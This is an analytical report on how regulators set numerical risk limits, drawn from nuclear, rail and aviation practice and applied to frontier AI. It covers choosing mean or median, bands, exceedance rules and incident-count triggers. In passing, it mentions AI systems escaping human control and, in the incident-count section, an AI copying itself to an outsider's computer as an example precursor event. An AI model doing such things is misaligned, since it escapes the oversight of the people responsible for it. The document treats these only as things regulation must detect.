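Regulators have set very different limits for disasters of the same size. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), by Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, surveys such limits to help the agency judge applications to carry natural gas by rail. Many of the limits are formulas that give the highest yearly frequency a regulator will accept for accidents with at least N deaths. The table shows the results for N = 1,000. Some regulators have two limits, and operators whose risk lies between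 them must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

| Rule | What the limit covers | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | A community near the route | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| US standard for liquefied natural gas | One facility | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Belgium, industrial sites | One site | 1 in 100 million | Same limit |
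| Netherlands, transport of dangerous goods | One kilometre of route | 1 in 100 million | Same limit |
| Switzerland, dangerous goods | 100 metres of road tunnel, or one site | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The strictest level that counts as acceptable is 10,000 times lower than the loosest. Koessler and colleagues, who cite the same survey, give a range from 1 in 1 million down to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. The difference comes from the UK limit, which they put at 1 in 1 million but which is 1 in 10 million by the survey's own formula.

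Some of the variation comes from the units. A 10-kilometre Swiss tunnel has 100 sections. If each carried exactly the acceptable risk, the risk for the whole tunnel would be one in a billion, only 100 times lower than the British figure. Even that comparison is loose, because the British limit protects a community and the Swiss limit applies to a stretch of road.

The unit in which a limit is set can also create loopholes. Under a limit per kilometre, a long route can pass while a short one fails, even if the expected number of deaths from accidents is the same on both. Ehrhart and colleagues therefore advised the Federal Railroad Administration to apply its limit to the whole route. A limit per conversation with an AI model would have the same weakness, because the total risk it allowed would grow as more people used the model.

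A rule can also allow no risk at all. Hong Kong treats any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, and Belgian authorities do not permit activities that could cause one. Taken literally, these rules require a frequency of zero, which a company can hardly prove for a chemical plant and could not prove for an AI model.

Regulators have set their limits in several ways. In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a person's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in any other accident. The risk from other accidents was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. Shipping regulators tried to weigh deaths against benefits. They took aviation as an example of an acceptable industry, estimated its benefit per death from its revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues note that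 this would work badly for AI, because many of its benefits, such as scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, but the same number can mean something very different in a new setting. The American nuclear limit, an annual risk of death of 5 in 10 million, applies to individuals within a mile of a power plant. An AI system could cause harm anywhere, and if everyone on Earth faced that risk, about 4,000 people would die each year on average. The same limit would also permit a 5-in-10-million chance each year of killing everyone at once.

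Ehrhart and colleagues conclude that people can estimate a risk mathematically, but that deciding whether it is acceptable is always a subjective judgement. For AI, that is a reason to have a government make the decision in public. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies when the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### What does the number cover?

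Suppose a law forbade companies from creating an annual risk above 1 in 10,000 of a disaster that kills more than 100,000 people. That limit could mean several different things, even though its numbers are exact.

The limit might apply to each model or to all models together. If 20 models each carried the permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, independently of each other, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 500 a year. A regulator could instead do what the British did with Concorde and divide a total of 1 in 10,000 among the 20 models, leaving each with 1 in 200,000. But the number of models keeps changing, and each new model would shrink every other model's share.

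The law would also have to say whether it limits the total risk or only the risk that AI adds. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. That is 30 times the limit in this imaginary law, so if the limit applied to total risk, the total would exceed it almost regardless of what any one AI company did. A limit on added risk avoids this problem, but AI companies measure added risk from different baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare the model with human performance. A model that adds a great deal of risk compared with an internet search may add very little compared with a human expert.

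A threshold also has to define when a model has caused a harm. Koessler and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. They add that a threshold could be limited to harm that comes directly from developing, releasing or using the model. This would include an attack planned with the model's help but exclude the hardship of workers whose jobs it replaced.

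The requirement that the harm would not have happened without the model works badly if several models are equally dangerous. If a terrorist could have used any of three models, the attack would still have happened if one of them had not existed. Under this test, none of the three companies would have caused the attack, even though it might have been impossible without AI. A law could close this gap by also limiting the combined risk from all models with similar capabilities.

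### Which number from an uncertain estimate?

Even when a law has settled all of this, assessors will give the regulator a range of values, and somebody has to choose which one to compare with the limit. That choice can decide the outcome, as an example with invented numbers shows.

The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The assessors use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to describe their uncertainty about a model's risk. The median is 1 in 100,000, so they think the true risk is equally likely to be above or below that value. The 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000, so they think there is a 5% chance that the true risk is higher than that.

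The model passes if the law uses the median, which is a tenth of the limit, but fails if the law uses the mean, which is about five times the limit. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and here it is 100 times the median. So σ is ln(100)/1.645, or about 2.8, and the mean is about 50 times the median, or about 5 in 10,000.

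Now suppose the company pays for more tests, which leave the median unchanged but lower the 95th percentile to 1 in 10,000. Then σ falls to about 1.4 and the mean to about 2.7 times the median, which is below the limit.

| Statistic | Before the extra tests | After the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 (passes) | 1 in 100,000 (passes) |
| Mean | 1 in 2,000 (fails) | 1 in 38,000 (passes) |
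| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 (fails) | 1 in 10,000 (exactly at the limit) |
| Chance that the true risk is above the limit | About 20% | 5% |

Of these statistics, the mean is closest to what people usually call the probability of a disaster. Someone who is unsure which of several rates is correct should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. Ord and colleagues did the same when they combined the case where a report is right with the case where it is wrong. If a regulator approved 10,000 models, each with the first estimate above, and their true risks followed this distribution, there would be about five disasters a year on average. A regulator using the median would have expected one every ten years.

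However, the mean depends mostly on the worst cases, where the evidence is thinnest, and this is a serious weakness. Before the extra tests, nearly 90% of the mean comes from the 5% of the distribution above 1 in 1,000. The mean also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the assessors had used one that is flat on a logarithmic scale, with the same median and 95th percentile, the mean would have been about 1 in 6,000, which is only a third as high but would still fail. Two honest teams could therefore agree on the median and 95th percentile and still report quite different means.

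For aircraft, the choice of statistic matters much less. If a lognormal estimate has a 95th percentile three times its median, its mean is only about 25% higher than the median, so the FAA can ask manufacturers to allow for uncertainty "in a conservative way" without specifying which statistic to use. A law on AI has to specify it, because the mean and the median may differ by a factor of 50. If the law required only that the estimated risk stay below 1 in 10,000, the company could cite the median and the regulator the mean, and both would be following the law.

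A rule that uses the mean also gives companies a reason to investigate. In this example, the model passes once the 95th percentile is below about 1 in 2,900, even if the median stays the same. Better evidence also helps companies under a rule that uses the 95th percentile, but they need more of it to pass. Under a rule that uses the median, the company gains nothing from reducing the uncertainty, and tests could only hurt it by showing that the risk is higher than it thought.

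Overconfidence can narrow a range as much as evidence can. A company could get the same result without the extra tests by telling its assessors to be less cautious about the upper end. Whoever checks the estimate therefore has to judge whether the range is wide enough, including whether it allows for the possibility that the threat model is wrong. This is harder than checking a median, because even many past cases may provide little evidence about the top 5%.

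### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to use risk thresholds despite these problems. A risk threshold is based on the harm itself, while a rule about capabilities may restrict a model that turns out to be harmless, or miss a danger that depends on something other than capabilities. A risk threshold also lets companies choose how to reduce the risk, so the law doesn't have to prescribe safety measures that may soon be out of date. But the regulator must then judge whether each company's risk estimate is sound, which takes a lot of expertise.

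Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. If a company measures the risk from cyberattacks and from biological weapons in expected deaths, it can see where its safety budget would save the most lives. If it sets capability thresholds without estimating risk, they could easily be strict for one danger and lax for another. As Koessler and colleagues admit, companies could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting a risk threshold. The comparison is also only fair if the estimates are about equally reliable. Estimates for cybercrime can draw on plenty of records, but nobody has yet seen an AI system cause a catastrophe by escaping human control.

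Another argument for a limit is that it can be set before a company builds its model. A company that has already spent a fortune on a model will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. If the limit is already fixed, the company can't do that, and it can't commission an estimate and then ignore it.

But when the limit is fixed, companies are more tempted to lower their risk estimates to stay under it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. They also suggest dividing the problem between separate assessors, who for a biological attack would each estimate how much a model helps with a different step, such as coming up with the idea, acquiring the materials, growing the pathogen, preparing it for use or releasing it.

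Dividing the steps among assessors makes it hard for any one of them to manipulate the total, but it doesn't correct errors they share, and those errors multiply. If five assessors each put the probability of their step at half its true value, the product is 1/32 of the true value.

Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and nobody expects a power company to answer for everything its customers do. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already handle this problem by limiting which consequences count. They think risk thresholds suit companies best where a single event could do great harm and no other business between the developer and the user could be held responsible.

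The strongest objection is still that the estimates are unreliable, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If a model exceeded the threshold, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to stop the release. It might instead have to run more tests, perhaps with outside testers.

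The other examples they give are weaker. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk but leave it unchanged because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. Allowing such exceptions brings back the temptation that a limit fixed in advance was supposed to remove, since a company that wants to release its model will usually find reasons to distrust a high risk estimate.

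The difficulty is smaller if the law separates the duty to respond from the choice of response. Exceeding the threshold could always trigger notification and more testing, even if the company disagrees with the estimate, while the decision to stop a release could also depend on other evidence. A false alarm would then lead to a few weeks of work, which is easier to justify than a ban when the estimate is doubtful. This fits the survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which experts largely agreed on further examination but were split on strict rules.

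### Numerical limits for AI since 2024

Koessler and colleagues left the numbers blank in their example of a risk threshold, which caps the added likelihood of harm at "Y percentage points". Much of the work since then has been on how to choose such numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) credits Caputo and colleagues, Murray and colleagues, and Wisakanto and colleagues, among others, with guidance on this in 2025. They use numerical risk tiers and models of particular scenarios to set capability thresholds more carefully, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended.

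Company practice has changed less. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most companies still rely on capability thresholds, and even companies that link these thresholds to general descriptions of harm often neglect how likely the harm is.

The lack of stated limits is especially clear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies. One company scored just 3% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Its policy refers to "severe harm" without defining it and commits the company to reducing risks to an "acceptable" level. One of its thresholds for cyberattacks is the point where a model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means that the company counts added risk, and "expected", in the statistical sense, means an average, but the threshold doesn't include a baseline, a time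 period or an amount.

The company argues in its defence that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. The evaluation accepts this but argues that the company will tolerate some level of risk anyway and should say what that level is. It recommends setting a maximum for each type of risk, preferably as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

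It is fair to ask a company to publish a numerical limit on the risk it will accept, because it accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. But the company may never have thought of that risk as a number, and inventing one for a policy document would not make its decisions safer. A published limit would be more useful if the company also had to publish the full range of its risk estimate for each new model and say which statistic it compared with the limit. Outsiders could then see whether a model passed because the evidence was good or because the company had chosen the median.

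## Do ranges, bands or words work better than one number?

A law could avoid the false precision of a single number by using a range, but that word can mean three things. An uncertainty range describes an estimate, for example that a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is probably between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A band is a fixed interval on a scale, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and assessors choose the band that best fits the risk. A zone lies between two limits that a regulator has chosen, and a particular duty applies to every risk inside it.

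Better evidence can narrow an uncertainty range, but it doesn't move the edges of a band or a zone, because the rule sets those. Even a risk whose exact size is known can lie between two limits, which only means the regulator considers it neither intolerable nor small enough to ignore.

### Two limits with a duty between them

British nuclear regulation has a zone of this kind. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 20 nuclear regulators and technical organisations. For an accident that kills 100 people, the UK regulator has an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower level of 1 in 10 million a year for a whole site. For the risk of death to a person outside the site, the levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. New facilities should at least meet the upper levels. The regulator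 will generally not spend resources seeking further improvements when risks are below the lower levels.

Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law this means, roughly, that the operator must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator therefore has to keep looking for such precautions until the risk is a hundred times lower than the upper level, whereas a single limit would give it no reason to improve once its risk was just below that limit.

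One complaint is that "reasonably practicable" is vague. Suppose an accident that would kill 100 people has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, and the site will run for another 40 years. Removing the risk would save 0.004 lives on average. If society is willing to spend £2 million to save a life, a precaution that removes the risk is worth £8,000. If the precaution costs £50,000, about six times as much, the operator has to take it if "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, but not if it means three times. An inspector can settle some of these cases by looking at what similar sites already do.

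The duty would be much harder to apply to AI, because the value of a precaution depends on the size of the risk. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth 200 times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom, so the argument over "grossly" would hardly matter. The range would also be too wide to fit between two limits a factor of 100 apart, wherever a regulator put them.

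### Regions with blurred edges

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, is advice for operators who want to change the terms of a reactor's licence, for example to test certain valves less often. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor's core. The operator calculates how much the change would increase this frequency, and the result falls into one of three regions.

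| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, normally without needing the reactor's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactive material, and the operator must use both sets. The numbers are only part of the decision. The change must also comply with existing regulations or come with a formal exemption, preserve several layers of protection and keep sufficient safety margins. The operator should monitor the change's effects.

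The guide describes its boundaries as "indicative values only". The NRC keeps them blurry so that it can use its judgement, and because the calculations are too approximate to settle which region a request belongs in. It reviews requests more intensively as their results get closer to a boundary. An operator whose result approaches or slightly exceeds a guideline has to explain what contributes most to the risk and how realistic those estimates are. It also has to say what benefit the change brings, whether it could get that benefit with a smaller increase in risk, and how much its earlier changes have added to the risk.

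Without that last question, small changes could add up to a large one. Ten changes that each add slightly less than 1 in a million would together add almost 1 in 100,000, although each would fall in the most lenient region. An AI company that updates its model every month could similarly stay within a limit on added risk by comparing each version only with the one before.

When the NRC decides on a request, the operator can argue for more lenient treatment than the calculated risk would normally get, perhaps because the calculation leaves out a benefit or uses deliberately high estimates for part of the risk. Some programmes instead let operators approve their own changes, but they must then treat the guideline as a firm limit. If a result exceeds it, the operator can still ask the NRC to review the case.

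That distinction matters for AI because companies mostly judge their own models. A blurred boundary may be sensible when an independent reviewer decides each case, but a company that judges itself could use it to excuse almost any result near the limit. A middle region can also have fixed limits, as in the South Korean rules described in Gordon and colleagues' survey. For a reactor with a total core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000, South Korea allows increases of less than 1 in a million, forbids those above 1 in 100,000, and requires a detailed assessment of anything in between.

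### How uncertainty enters the comparison

The NRC's guide compares its limits with the mean of the uncertainty range from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the risk of an accident from the ways it could happen. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the mean in a typical reactor analysis falls at about the 70th to 80th percentile, so it is somewhat more cautious than the median.

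If the estimates are lognormally distributed, a mean at those percentiles implies a 95th percentile about 6 to 16 times the median. In the earlier example of an AI model, the 95th percentile was 100 times the median, which puts the mean at about the 92nd percentile. The mean is therefore a more reasonable choice for reactors than for AI.

Reviewers sort results by their mean into four groups: well below the guideline, closer but not challenging it, challenging it, and clearly exceeding it. If the mean is in the second group and the 95th percentile is in the third, reviewers still place the case in the second. They may examine the distribution more closely if the mean itself challenges the guideline. So the width of the range mainly affects how carefully they look, though a long upper tail can also change the group by raising the mean.

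The mean can also be too low if the calculation leaves out uncertainty that several parts of a system share. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a system that fails only if two valves both fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000, and multiplying the two gives about 2.3 in a million. But the valves are the same type, and nobody knows that type's true failure rate. If it is higher than expected, it is higher for both valves. Accounting for this raises the mean to 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high.

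If X is the unknown failure probability, the chance that both valves fail is the average of X², which is larger than the square of the average of X. This can happen even if one valve's failure never causes the other's, so it is a different problem from two flight computers sharing a software fault. AI safeguards could have the same problem as the valves. If a company estimates the reliability of two filters from the same small set of attempted attacks, multiplying their average failure rates will make the combination look safer than it is.

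The mean reflects only the uncertainties that analysts included in the calculation. An operator tests a disputed assumption by repeating the calculation with reasonable alternatives and checking that the result generally stays in the same region. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the original. Experts disagree about which AI threat models are reasonable, so this test would exclude very little or a great deal, depending on who applied it.

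Some risks are missing from the analysis. The NRC gives the example of how well an organisation runs its plant, which no existing method can calculate. An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting what it changes. If the analysis doesn't cover fires, for instance, the operator can leave equipment that limits fire damage as it is. This approach would suit AI better. A company that can't estimate the risk of letting a model control laboratory equipment could release the model without that access.

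### A rule with three outcomes

A law could also use the whole uncertainty range instead of a single value from it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the law defines the range as the 5th to the 95th percentile. A model passes if its whole range is below the limit and fails if its whole range is above. If the range includes the limit, the company must take a specified step, such as commissioning more tests.

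This seems fair because it gives a definite answer only when the evidence supports one. The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be.

| Distance from the median to each end of the range | Passes if the median is below | Fails if the median is above |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| A factor of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A factor of 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
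| A factor of 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

With the range in the third row, a model could have a median risk 100 times the limit and still not fail outright. Nearly every model that people seriously disagree about would fall between passing and failing. In the outbreak forecasts, for example, any limit between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100 a year falls within the middle half of the forecasts.

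With the same limit and the same ranges, a law with three outcomes can be very strict or very lenient, depending on what it requires of the company in the middle outcome. If the company may not release the model until it passes, the rule is the same as a limit on the 95th percentile, the upper end of the range. If the company may release the model after notifying the regulator, the rule stops a release only when the lower end of the range is above the limit.

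The rule also rewards a company for reporting more uncertainty when its whole range is just above the limit. If the company extends the lower end of the range to below the limit, it avoids failing and faces the milder middle duty, although its model is no safer. This gives it little reason to do the research that would confirm the danger. The middle duty has to be burdensome enough that the company would rather find out whether the risk is above the limit.

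### Acting on the chance of exceeding a limit

Another kind of rule fires when the probability that the unknown risk R exceeds the limit T reaches a set level α, or P(R > T) ≥ α. With α at 5%, this is almost the same as comparing the 95th percentile with the limit, so this rule also uses one number from the range. It has the advantage of requiring the lawmaker to say openly how much doubt is acceptable.

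One way to choose α is to compare the harm from a false alarm, F, with the harm from a missed detection, M. If p is the probability that the risk exceeds the limit, acting is worthwhile when the expected harm from a missed detection, p × M, is greater than the expected harm from a false alarm, (1 − p) × F. This is true when p is greater than F/(F + M), so α should be F/(F + M). If a missed detection is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, α should be 1 in 20, or 5%. People will disagree about how much worse a missed detection is, but that is the right question to debate.

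The formula gives every missed detection the same weight, which is a weakness when the range is wide. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of posing a risk of 1 in a million a year. The first has a 5% chance of posing a risk of 2 in 10,000 instead, and the second has a 5% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 10. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the rule treats the two models identically, even though their mean risks are about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 200.

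*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes an exceedance rule for AI systems that could harm democracy, for example by manipulating elections. It combines seven types of risk into an "Incident Severity Score" and sets separate triggers for three responses. The triggers change gradually as the rule is introduced over six years.

| Response | Initial trigger | Trigger after six years |
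|---|---|---|
| Enhanced monitoring | 10% chance of a score of at least 0.2 | 15% chance of at least 0.3 |
| Regulatory review | 5% chance of at least 0.5 | 10% chance of at least 0.6 |
| Emergency response | 1% chance of at least 0.8 | 5% chance of at least 0.75 |

Sahoo and Chhawacharia give no derivation for these numbers, and their explanation doesn't match them. They say that the score thresholds fall as institutions mature, which would make the triggers more sensitive, but two of the three thresholds rise. The required probabilities also rise, so monitoring and review would both become harder to trigger.

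Another problem is that the formula's probability is the share of past incidents whose severity scores reached the threshold. As written, the formula would give the same probability for any new system a regulator assessed. If no past incident had scored at least 0.8, the initial emergency trigger could not fire, however dangerous the new system looked. A rule for unprecedented harms needs a probability that describes the system under assessment, including the assessors' uncertainty about it.

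Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to calibrate the thresholds on known failures, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, China's social credit systems and content moderation during the 2020 elections. Testing the rule on past cases is a good idea, but a handful is too few to tell whether the trigger should be a probability of 1% or 5%. The test would also need a sample of systems that caused no serious harm, to measure how often the rule raises false alarms.

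The proposal is more cautious about what happens after a trigger. High scores are supposed to start deliberation and review by the affected communities, with no automatic penalty. However, its section on enforcement uses ordinary thresholds on a single number instead of the probabilities. Safety committees get powers over any application with a score above 0.6, and in extreme cases they can suspend one with a score above 0.8.

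### Fixed bands

Bands are meant to make estimation easier. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should place unprecedented risks in wide bands, because an exact probability would suggest precision they don't have. Its method has nine levels of likelihood. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. The seven levels in between span eleven factors of ten, so some must cover more than one.

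Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with separate measures for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other effects. A table converts each of the 54 combinations of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors must record their assumptions and evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. This record may be more useful to a regulator than the risk level, because an outsider can check it.

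Assessors estimate a likelihood by breaking a scenario into steps. In a simple case, they multiply the chances that a model has a dangerous capability, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. But this multiplies the uncertainty too. If each of the three chances lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and putting it into a single band would hide most of that range.

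Bands also don't remove disagreement. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts would cover three tenfold bands, from "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000" up to "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100". When a team's estimates differ widely, Wisakanto and colleagues have the members compare their assumptions and then use the highest estimate that remains. This guards against underestimating a risk, but larger teams will tend to get higher results. If about two thirds of assessors land within a factor of ten of the truth and their errors are independent, the highest of three estimates before any discussion would typically be about 7 times too high, and the highest of ten about 30 times too high.

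The method for combining scenarios can also understate risk. For each aspect of a system, the summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. But if ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm, the combined chance is about 1 in 100, and the reported level doesn't rise. A careful reader could notice this from a second table, which shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of likelihood and severity, but a trigger based only on the highest level wouldn't account for the added risk.

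Experts from other high-risk fields reviewed the method and liked how it divides up scenarios and records uncertainty. They also suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. The spreadsheet was still in early user testing in 2025. The review doesn't show whether separate teams would give the same system the same risk level, which a regulator would want to know before using the levels in a rule.

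Even if teams did agree, a small change in one estimate could still move a system from risk level 5 to level 6, and so bring it under a law that applied to level 6 and above. With bands, the assessor doesn't have to give an exact number, but someone has to choose exact numbers for the edges of the bands. Bands are therefore better for deciding which risks deserve a closer look than for deciding whether a company may release a model.

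### Words

Nuclear regulators sometimes use words instead of numbers. According to Gordon and colleagues' survey, France's objective for new plants is that "unacceptable consequences" should have a "negligible" frequency, but France doesn't define those consequences. The Netherlands requires new plants to have "practically eliminated" large early releases. Finland uses similar words for early releases that would require measures to protect the public, but Gordon and colleagues add that the frequency of these releases is typically below the limit for large releases, 1 in 2 million a year.

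The severity of an accident can be as unclear as its likelihood. Finland counts a radioactive release as large if it contains more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a threshold that an inspector can check against a calculation. Hungary defines "large" and "early" only in words. Two regulators could therefore set the same frequency limit for "large releases" but forbid different accidents.

Readers may misinterpret a probability word even when it is defined somewhere else. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood the phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel has published a numerical meaning for each phrase, such as a probability below 10% for "very unlikely". People who read the phrases in sentences from the panel's reports tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers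 were closer to the official meanings when the sentences also included the numbers.

These experiments tested how the public understands scientific reports, but a lawyer reading a statute would probably look up the definition. The experiments also involved much larger probabilities than most triggers for catastrophe would use. The climate panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. If an AI law borrowed that scale, a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in a billion would have the same name.

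An undefined scale is even less useful for setting a trigger. Suppose a company describes the risk from one model as "very low" and the risk from its successor as "low". Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or risen a hundredfold. The company could also keep the label "very low" while its estimate rose, and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its own rule.

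The aviation rule combines words and numbers more successfully. The words "extremely improbable" allow for engineering judgement when the data are poor, and the guideline of one in a billion limits how far that judgement can vary. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would first need enough evidence to say which models meet the number.

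## When can incident counts work as a trigger?

A rule based on incident counts doesn't need an estimate of probability. It might require an inspection after the third incident in a year, and anyone with the records could check the count. But a rule based on counting catastrophes can't be triggered until one has happened. A useful rule therefore has to be based on precursors, which are less severe and more frequent events, including near misses, that could have led to a catastrophe.

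A count of precursors can work as a trigger only if dangerous systems produce noticeably more of them than safe ones. Even then, chance makes the two harder to tell apart, because a safe system can have a high count in some years and a dangerous system can have a low one.

### How many incidents should it take?

In an invented example, a safe system averages one incident a year and a dangerous system averages four. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k incidents is λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the yearly average.

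Suppose the trigger is three incidents in a year. The safe system has a 37% chance of no incidents, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. That leaves about an 8% chance of three or more, so the rule gives a false alarm in about one year in twelve. The dangerous system has only a 24% chance of fewer than three incidents, so the rule fires in 76% of years.

| Trigger | Safe system sets it off | Dangerous system sets it off |
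|---|---|---|
| 1 incident in a year | 63% | 98% |
| 3 incidents in a year | 8% | 76% |
| 3 in a year, with half of incidents unreported | 1% | 32% |
| 2 in a year, with half of incidents unreported | 9% | 59% |
| 7 incidents in three years | 3% | 95% |

A trigger at one incident catches the dangerous system almost every year, but it also fires in most years for the safe one. A trigger at three is much better, though a regulator who watched 20 safe systems would still get one or two false alarms a year.

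If half the incidents go unreported, the trigger at three catches the dangerous system in only 32% of years. A regulator who knew this could lower the trigger to two, which would raise detection to 59%, with false alarms in 9% of years. Both figures are still worse than those for the original rule with full reporting. But the regulator usually doesn't know how many reports are missing.

A longer window reduces both kinds of error. Over three years, the safe system averages three incidents and the dangerous one 12, so a trigger at seven separates them well. But the dangerous system keeps having incidents while regulators wait, and the company may have replaced the model before the three years are up.

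The number of incidents that should trigger regulation depends on how often a safe system would produce them. If a safe AI system would copy itself to an outsider's computer only once in 100 years, a one-event trigger would give a false alarm in 1% of years, so the regulator could reasonably act on the first case. One case of minor rule-breaking is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, because even a fairly safe model may break minor rules now and then.

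The Poisson formula also assumes that incidents don't come in clusters. When they do, both false alarms and missed dangers become more common. For example, if each underlying fault causes four incidents at once and the yearly averages stay at one and four, the safe system has a cluster every four years on average. A trigger set at three incidents is then met in 22% of years instead of 8%. The dangerous system has one cluster a year on average, and it meets the trigger in 63% of years instead of 76%.

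### Shutdown counts at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used counts as triggers since 2000. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns, in which operators or automatic systems suddenly stop the nuclear reaction. Most do no damage, but each one requires safety equipment to work, and an accident can follow if it fails.

The NRC divides the number of shutdowns in the past year by the hours the reactor was running, then multiplies by 7,000, which is about the number of hours a typical reactor runs in a year, according to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*. The result puts the plant in one of four colour bands. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) derives the limits of the bands, and its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the response to each band.

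| Band | Shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Basis for the limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | | Routine inspections |
| White | More than 3 | About 95% of plants had stayed in Green | The operator analyses the causes, and inspectors review the analysis |
| Yellow | More than 6 | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 100,000 a year | Inspectors also check how far the problem extends and whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
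| Red | More than 25 | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 10,000 a year | A broad inspection, a meeting with the NRC's commissioners and possibly an order to shut down |

The limit of 3 comes from past performance. The industry supplied each plant's highest recorded value, and the NRC chose a round number that about 95% of plants had not exceeded. It considered using the average plus two standard deviations, but a few very bad plants would have made that limit too lenient.

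Analysts derived the limits of 6 and 25 by increasing the shutdown rate in risk models of a sample of plants and measuring how much the core damage frequency rose. They chose the rise of 1 in 100,000 to match the NRC's guide on licence changes, which normally rules out larger increases. The regulator does this difficult calculation once, and afterwards everyone can just count shutdowns. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, in which a risk threshold would help set a capability threshold.

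The calculation also showed that shutdowns are only weakly linked to disaster. A reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly about every two weeks to exceed the Red limit. For some other indicators, the estimated risk hardly changed even when analysts assumed much worse values, so the NRC had to set those limits in other ways. Unplanned changes in power, for instance, have a White limit but no Yellow or Red one. AI incidents could also be easy to count but have little to do with catastrophe.

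The NRC did not allow for chance variation when it set the limit of 6 shutdowns. A plant that runs 7,000 hours a year and averages four shutdowns would exceed that limit in about 11% of years, according to the Poisson formula. The NRC considered this acceptable because a colour is only an indicator of performance. The NRC's response fits that reasoning fairly well, since a Yellow result leads to an inspection, while an order to close the plant requires a further decision.

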